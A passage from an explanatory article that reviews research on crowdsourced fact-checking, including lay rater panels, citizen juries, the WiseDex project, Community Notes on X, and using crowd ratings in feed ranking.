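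Something like this may have happened in Aslett's first and fifth experiments, where belief in true articles rose more than belief in false ones. In the three before-and-after experiments, belief in false articles rose more, so people became worse at telling true articles from false ones. Resnick's design is more like the first and fifth experiments, since it used separate groups who each rated an article once.

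In Resnick's experiment, though, searching seems to have done more than make people trusting. In both research conditions, more articles drew a consensus of 7, "false or extremely misleading", and more also drew a consensus of 1. A direct test would be whether searching raised or lowered lay raters' scores for the articles that the journalists considered most misleading.

The age of the articles does not fully explain the conflict. Aslett's third experiment used articles several months old, about as old as many of Resnick's, and searching still increased belief in the false ones by almost as much as when they were new.

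Requiring people to search doesn't seem to be enough either. Aslett and colleagues required a search in their fifth experiment and checked that people had done it, but that experiment had the largest effect on belief in false articles. Resnick's raters also had to choose the best evidence they found and paste in the link. That might make people read the results more critically, but nobody has compared the two instructions.

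The choice of raters is a more promising explanation. Aslett's team removed people who failed simple attention checks. Resnick's raters had to pass quizzes on the instructions and on politics, and they knew they could lose the work if their predictions of other raters' opinions were too far off. In Aslett's fifth experiment, people with lower digital literacy were more likely to search by pasting in a headline and to see unreliable sites. If Resnick's qualification test removed many such people, his raters may have been unusually good at searching. The same selection problem makes his comparison between conditions harder to interpret. Researchers could test this explanation by having screened and unscreened people search for evidence on the same new articles, then scoring them both individually and as panels.

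### Planted evidence

Even if searching helped in 2020, it may stop helping once platforms act on the results. Resnick and colleagues warn that people who spread disinformation could plant pages that seem to corroborate a false story, then link to those pages to raise them in search results. Some already pose as different characters to appeal to the left and the right.

Low-quality publishers already do some of this. Aslett and colleagues describe sites that optimize their pages for search engines, repeat distinctive phrases that readers will later search for, and reuse one another's stories. If all the raters on a panel found the same planted page, they would make the same mistake, and adding more raters wouldn't correct it. Resnick's collective-research condition seems especially vulnerable because it sends everyone to at most four links. People who search separately use different words,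 so some of them may not find the planted page.

### Evidence from newer and live crowds

Crowds still vary a lot in how accurately they classify statements, from 57% to 84% in the studies listed in *Crowdsourced Fact-checking* (La Barbera, Maddalena and colleagues, 2024). In two of the weaker studies, each worker had to make 99 separate assessments of 11 statements, some of them more than a decade old. La Barbera's team reran these two studies with a better task and a recruitment platform known for more careful workers, and the crowds agreed with experts significantly more. Because the team made several changes at once, it can't tell which ones mattered.

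Volunteers on Cofacts, a Taiwanese fact-checking site, often answer queries sooner than professionals do, according to research by Andy Zhao described in Cornell's *Misinformation Meets Its Match* (2023). La Barbera and colleagues, describing the same research, add that the crowd was about as accurate as the experts but often relied on existing professional knowledge. Such a crowd can spread a fact-check quickly, but it may struggle with a new claim that no professional has examined.

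The most recent test took place during the 2025 Australian federal election. In *Monitoring misinformation, building discernment*, Kruger, Howe and Saletta (2026) trained volunteers to watch their social media feeds for six weeks, submit posts that seemed misleading, and assess each other's submissions. Of the 419 people who signed up, 90 took part, and about a tenth of those did most of the work. The participants submitted 592 posts and made more than 3,000 assessments, sorting the posts into 17 categories such as false content, cherry-picking and rage bait. Their submissions covered every major election story that the Australian Associated Press fact-checked in the same period.

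On posts with several assessments, an average of 64.7% of the volunteers chose the most common category. They could see each other's answers before giving their own, so they may have agreed less if they had answered independently. To measure accuracy, Kruger and colleagues had one postgraduate researcher check 30 posts, 24 of which the volunteers had classified as false and six as true. The researcher agreed with the volunteers in 81% of cases, but much agreement would arise by chance because most of the posts were in one category. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was only 0.42.

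The volunteers also leaned left, despite advertising aimed at both sides. The center-left Labor government was the target of 53% of the submitted posts with an identifiable target. As the incumbent, it may have attracted the most misinformation, but left-leaning volunteers may also have been quicker to notice falsehoods about their own side. Because the volunteers chose which posts to submit, the study can't separate these explanations.

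## What platforms could do with crowd ratings

How good a panel has to be depends on how a platform uses its verdict. Resnick and colleagues discuss three uses, which differ in how quickly the verdict is needed and how much harm a wrong one does.

### Three jobs and their cost

The easiest use of crowd ratings is to decide what professional fact-checkers should look at first. In Facebook's Community Review pilot, paid reviewers described an item's main factual claim and then judged whether it was true. A mistaken flag wastes some of a fact-checker's time, so ratings from a few people reading headlines may be good enough. But this use requires fact-checkers to receive the flags, and Meta has ended its partnership with them in the United States, as Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) note in *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*.

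Panels could also guide enforcement, meaning decisions to label a post, show it to fewer people or remove it. Platforms' paid moderators work from detailed rules about forbidden claims, such as Twitter's former rule against tweets that "misrepresent the protective effect of vaccines". A panel could judge a post before anyone had written a rule or published a fact-check about it. Mistakes would affect users directly, so it would be worth paying raters to search for evidence. Speed would also matter. In the experiment, the median article took more than 18 hours to collect all 54 ratings from people who searched, although a smaller panel would finish sooner.

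Resnick and his co-authors favor a slower use, the citizen jury, in which a platform assigns lay people to cases. Juries could hear appeals, provide the benchmark for public reports on how well a platform enforces its rules, and produce training data for moderators and software. This work involves fewer cases, so a platform could have jurors search for evidence and even deliberate. Jurors also wouldn't need to judge fresh news, which crowds may not be able to do.

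The researchers paid 50 cents for a rating without research and $1 for a rating with it. Rounding the experiment's rater equivalences up to whole people gives these prices per article:

| Quality to match | No research | Individual research | Collective research |
|---|---|---|---|
| One journalist | 8 raters, $4 | 4 raters, $4 | 4 raters, $4 |
| Two journalists | more than 54 raters, over $27 | 8 raters, $8 | 14 raters, $14 |
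| Three journalists | more than 54 raters, over $27 | 16 raters, $16 | more than 54 raters, over $54 |

The published paper gives a different figure for the top left cell, eleven raters at $5.50, but this conflicts with its results table, where 7.69 raters without research equal one journalist. Eight raters cost $4, the same as with research. Research therefore saves no money for a platform that only wants to match one journalist's judgment, but it is the only affordable way to match two or three. The prices for collective research leave out the cost of finding the links.

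Judging 1,000 articles a day at $16 each would cost about $5.8 million a year, which a large platform could easily pay. Judging a million posts a day at $4 each would cost nearly $1.5 billion a year. Resnick and colleagues conclude that panels are too expensive for judging even a tiny fraction of all posts, but that panels might be able to handle news if they judged each article once instead of judging every post that links to it.

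### Label it, show it less or remove it?

A misleadingness rating of 5 isn't enough to determine what a platform should do about an article. The raters who searched for evidence in Resnick's experiment also said whether platforms should inform readers with a label, reduce the article's distribution, or remove it. They could choose more than one action. *Remove, Reduce, Inform* (Atreja, Hemphill and Resnick, 2023) analyzes their answers.

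| | Inform | Reduce | Remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings in favor | 34% | 27% | 12% |
| Articles with a majority in favor, out of 368 | 104 | 70 | 12 |
| Same, liberals only | 118 | 80 | 15 |
| Same, conservatives only | 108 | 74 | 22 |
| Average share of raters who disagreed with the majority | 24% | 21% | 11% |

Whenever a majority wanted an article shown to fewer people, a majority also wanted it labeled, so raters evidently saw a label as the milder step. But they often disagreed about labels, with support between 30% and 70% on 146 articles. For example, 45% wanted a label on an article that said Republicans had removed the only polling place in a mostly Hispanic city in Kansas, when officials had moved it outside the center, far from any bus stop. Only one article had more than 70% support for removal.

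Liberals and conservatives did not differ significantly in how often they wanted platforms to act, but they disagreed about which articles to act on. For articles from sources with no known political leaning, the share of liberals who wanted a label and the share of conservatives who did had a correlation of 0.92. The correlation fell to 0.79 for pro-conservative sources and 0.66 for pro-liberal ones, because each side was more lenient toward sources that favored it. Raters also disagreed with others on their own side, so politics doesn't explain all the disagreement.

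Atreja and colleagues then tested whether a platform needs to ask raters which actions they want. They fitted a formula that predicts the share of raters who want each action from an article's average scores for misleadingness and for the harm of being misinformed about its topic, both out of 7. Above about 3.95 for misleadingness, the formula always predicts a majority for a label, and above 4.85 it also predicts a majority for reduced distribution. When the harm score is higher, a lower misleadingness score is enough. An article that scores 4 for misleadingness and 3 for harm gets only a label, but with a harm score of 5 it would also get reduced distribution. No article that scores below 5 for misleadingness qualifies for removal.

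A platform that followed the formula would displease only slightly more raters than one that followed the majority's stated wishes. For labels, average disagreement would rise from 23.57% to 23.76%. One reason is that the formula mostly errs on articles where opinion is evenly divided, so about half the raters would object to either decision. The formula can still leave out things that matter to people. Raters gave a satirical article about Bill Clinton 6 for misleadingness and 4 for harm. The formula predicts from those scores that about half would want it removed, but only 38% did, perhaps because raters recognized it as a joke.

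The same people gave the scores and then the preferences, and they may have tried to be consistent. Atreja and colleagues suggest testing whether one group's scores can predict another group's preferences. They also point out that requiring only a simple majority is a choice. Requiring two-thirds support would mean fewer interventions, but it would leave more people dissatisfied overall and could fail to protect a minority group targeted by dangerous rumors.

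### Would people accept a jury's verdict?

If many people will dislike any decision a platform makes, the platform needs a process that they accept anyway. Martel and colleagues, who include Resnick, surveyed 3,000 Americans in the summer of 2023 about who should decide whether content is harmfully misleading. Each respondent used a seven-point scale to rate 20 hypothetical decision-makers on five questions about matters such as trust and fairness. The researchers told respondents to suppose that they disagreed with the decision, because legitimacy matters most in that case.

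There were nine kinds of decision-maker. The scores below are for panels that did not discuss cases. Each lay jury had three members, who had not passed any test.

| Decision-maker | Average legitimacy, out of 7 |
|---|---|
| Experts in the subject, such as health professionals | 4.17 |
| Professional fact-checkers | 4.14 |
| Professional journalists | 3.72 |
| Politically balanced lay jury | 3.61 |
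| Nationally representative lay jury | 3.45 |
| Jury of the platform's users | 3.15 |
| Computer algorithm | 2.97 |
| Head of the company | 2.79 |
| Coin flip | 2.78 |

People trusted lay juries more when they had 30 members instead of three, but increasing the number to 3,000 didn't increase trust further. Requiring jurors to pass a test of news knowledge and reasoning also increased trust, and letting them discuss did so in most cases. A nationally representative jury with all three improvements scored 4.21 and a politically balanced one scored 4.15, about the same as subject experts who didn't discuss. Discussion raised the experts' score to about 4.33, but when respondents had to choose between two decision-makers, they picked the best lay juries as often as experts who discussed.

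Republicans rated the best lay juries above expert panels with discussion, while Democrats preferred the expert panels. But even Republicans preferred experts to a basic jury of three, so a platform can't win over conservatives by replacing fact-checkers with just any group of ordinary users.

In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) showed Facebook users real, divisive posts, each with a randomly chosen decision to keep or remove it. They attributed the decisions to paid contractors, an algorithm, an expert panel or a jury of users. Among the 93 people who gave usable responses, expert panels scored 1.7 points higher than juries on a legitimacy scale with a 20-point range. The researchers had expected juries to score higher. Some participants objected that randomly chosen jurors "could be just about anybody".

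The two studies are easy to reconcile, because Pan's team tested only a jury of users, the weakest of the three lay juries in the later survey. Pan's team's other main result, which is harder for a platform to act on, was that moving from strong disagreement with a decision to strong agreement changed its legitimacy by about 7.4 points, more than four times the gap between experts and juries. Martel's respondents imagined disagreeing in the abstract, and might have been less forgiving about an actual post.

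Features that make a jury popular may not make it more accurate. Discussion could expose a bad source or persuade everyone to believe it. Resnick's raters judged alone, so the experiment can't show which is more likely.

### WiseDex

Resnick led WiseDex, an attempt to build juries into a working moderation system. The project brought together researchers from Michigan, the University of Washington and MIT, the nonprofit Meedan and the company TrustLab, with funding from the US National Science Foundation (NSF). Platforms have broad rules against misinformation but miss many of the posts that break them, especially in languages other than English, and WiseDex was meant to address this. The team's proposal for a second round of funding, *NSF Convergence Accelerator Track F*, cites a sample in which Facebook failed to label 29% of English-language misinformation and 70% of Spanish-language misinformation.

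The team planned a large database of specific false claims, such as "COVID vaccines suppress the immune response". WiseDex's *Public Executive Summary* sets out four stages for adding a claim:

1. Crowd workers search for suspicious posts, which join published fact-checks and cases that moderators have passed on.
2. Other workers, with software that groups similar posts, formulate a specific claim that covers some of them.
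3. An expert compiles a casebook of arguments and evidence, and a representative lay jury deliberates and decides whether the claim is misleading and harmful.
4. Workers and AI tools produce search terms in several languages, plus example posts that do and don't make the claim.

A platform could then run the searches and send the results to its moderators. At least one result in ten had to match the claim, so people would still need to check them. One jury verdict could cover thousands of posts, which largely solves the cost problem. The casebook is the weak point because all the jurors rely on the same evidence. Under the design, jurors could send back a casebook they found incomplete or biased, and outsiders could appeal with new evidence.

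The team hoped to profile 1,400 claims in two years, but the NSF turned down the proposal. WiseDex ended in 2023 and its website is now an archive. Some of its work on juries continued in the legitimacy survey, whose five authors included Resnick and three other former members of the team.

In February 2024, after the project had ended, Republican-led House committees attacked its $750,000 grant. They accused the NSF of paying for AI tools that technology companies could use for censorship (The Washington Times, 2024). In *Ranking Members Lofgren, Foushee, and Stevens React to Republican Judiciary Committee* (2024), three House Democrats called the Republican report part of a "year-long intimidation of scientists".

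### Assigned juries and Community Notes

The largest crowd system in use works differently. On X, volunteers write short notes to correct or add context to posts, and other volunteers rate whether the notes are helpful. About 930,000 people had written or rated at least one by the time of *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025). A note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. X's published algorithm models each rating roughly like this:

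predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The software estimates the viewpoints from past ratings, without asking about anyone's politics. If only one side likes a note, the last term accounts for its support and the helpfulness score stays low. Support from both sides raises the helpfulness score, and X publishes the note if the score is high enough.

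Averaging a balanced jury's ratings can produce a different result. Suppose nine liberals rate an article 7 for misleadingness and nine conservatives rate it 1. The average is 4, just enough for a label under Atreja's formula, although half the jury sees nothing wrong with the article. A note about it on X would probably never appear. X's rule protects readers from one-sided verdicts but leaves many disputed posts without a correction. ISD's *The trust consensus paradox* found that sound notes on political posts often went unpublished, and Social Media Lab, which tracks the system, estimates that about nine in ten of all proposed notes never appear.

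The notes that do appear are often late. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) reports that they went up an average of 65.7 hours after the post. A few very slow notes can raise an average a lot, and ISD's median delay was just over 15 hours. The process also takes a lot of volunteers' time. The R Street Institute (2026) calculated that X collects 908 ratings for every human-written note that succeeds, compared with 304 for AI-written notes, which now appear alongside them. Most of those ratings presumably go to notes that fail. A jury of 16 needs far fewer ratings, but someone has to pay for them.

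Resnick and colleagues object to the X model mainly because users choose what to rate, which invites manipulation. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes, Tow Center Speaks to Contributors* describes Telegram channels that urged followers to vote down particular notes. Assigning cases would make such campaigns much harder. A group that made up 2% of the pool would on average fill 2% of the seats on any jury, however much its members cared about the case. Resnick had studied a precedent on the discussion site Slashdot, which assigned users other people's moderation decisions to review.

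Resnick's Community Notes Monitor let the public check X's system. It tracked the number and speed of notes, displayed the proposed and approved notes for particular dates, and showed how the algorithm counted the votes on each one. Michigan's Center for Social Media Responsibility (CSMR) keeps the monitor's data from January 2021 to May 2026 but no longer updates it.

### Using ratings to rank a feed

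Labels and removals affect only the posts that someone has judged. Ranking affects everything in a feed, and platforms base much of it on engagement: the clicks, shares, comments and viewing time that they expect a post to receive. Crowd ratings could provide a quality signal to use in place of engagement or beside it. Since no platform could pay a panel to judge every post, it would work from a sample:

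1. Panels search for evidence and rate a sample of news posts.
2. A model learns to predict the panels' average ratings from features such as the text, the source and who shares the post.
3. The model predicts a rating for every other news post.
4. The ranking formula combines that prediction with expected engagement.

In a hypothetical example, two posts discuss a city's water supply. One, headlined "They are poisoning you and hiding it", has an expected engagement of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the model predicts a misleadingness rating of 6. The other reports the latest test results and has an expected engagement of 0.6 and a predicted rating of 2. Converting the ratings into quality scores from 0 to 1 gives the alarming post 0.17 and the report 0.83.

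| Weight on quality | Alarming post | Test results | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.60 | Alarming post |
| 20% | 0.75 | 0.65 | Alarming post |
| 50% | 0.53 | 0.72 | Test results |

The order changes when quality makes up about 31% of the score. Research cannot settle the right weight, because it depends on how much engagement a platform is willing to give up. The signal measures only misleadingness, so a dull but accurate post gets the top score, and the rating means little for a holiday photo. The model would also learn any bias the panels share and apply it to millions of posts.

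Resnick's experiment did not test any of this. His team did not train a ranking model or change anyone's feed. The closest idea in his published work is a suggestion by Atreja and colleagues that raters could give each item a single score for whether it deserves action, and that a platform could reduce the item's distribution in proportion to that score.

Raters who know that their answers affect a feed might lie to promote their own side. Epstein, Pennycook and Rand tested this in *Will the Crowd Game the Algorithm?* (2020) by asking 984 Americans how much they trusted various news sites and telling half of them that the answers would inform social media rankings. That half gave slightly more polarized ratings but distinguished mainstream sites from hyperpartisan and fake ones just as well as the other half. The result is encouraging about ordinary raters, but it is weaker evidence about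 organized campaigns or about ratings of individual articles, where a rater can condemn one damaging story without distrusting a whole newspaper.

Resnick has recently shown more interest in rewarding agreement across political divides. In *Can algorithms bring us closer together?* (Hindi, 2025), he says people have to accept that "the outrageous stuff is engaging", but he thinks algorithms may be able to promote understanding instead. According to Columbia Journalism Review, X has experimented with something similar by promoting posts liked by people who usually disagree. Because such a signal is based on common ground rather than accuracy, it could reward a false story that both sides like, whereas a rating of misleadingness would count against it.

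A platform that changed its ranking would also need to know whether people were seeing less misinformation. Resnick's Iffy Quotient, which tracked attention to unreliable sites, offered a rough outside check. By Resnick's account, Twitter's score rose sharply during and just after Elon Musk's takeover in 2022, then declined modestly from early 2024. Facebook's rose sharply from September 2024 and roughly matched Twitter's for the final year of data, which ended in July 2025. The measure is based on ratings of whole sites, so it misses misleading stories in reputable newspapers and counts accurate stories on unreliable sites.
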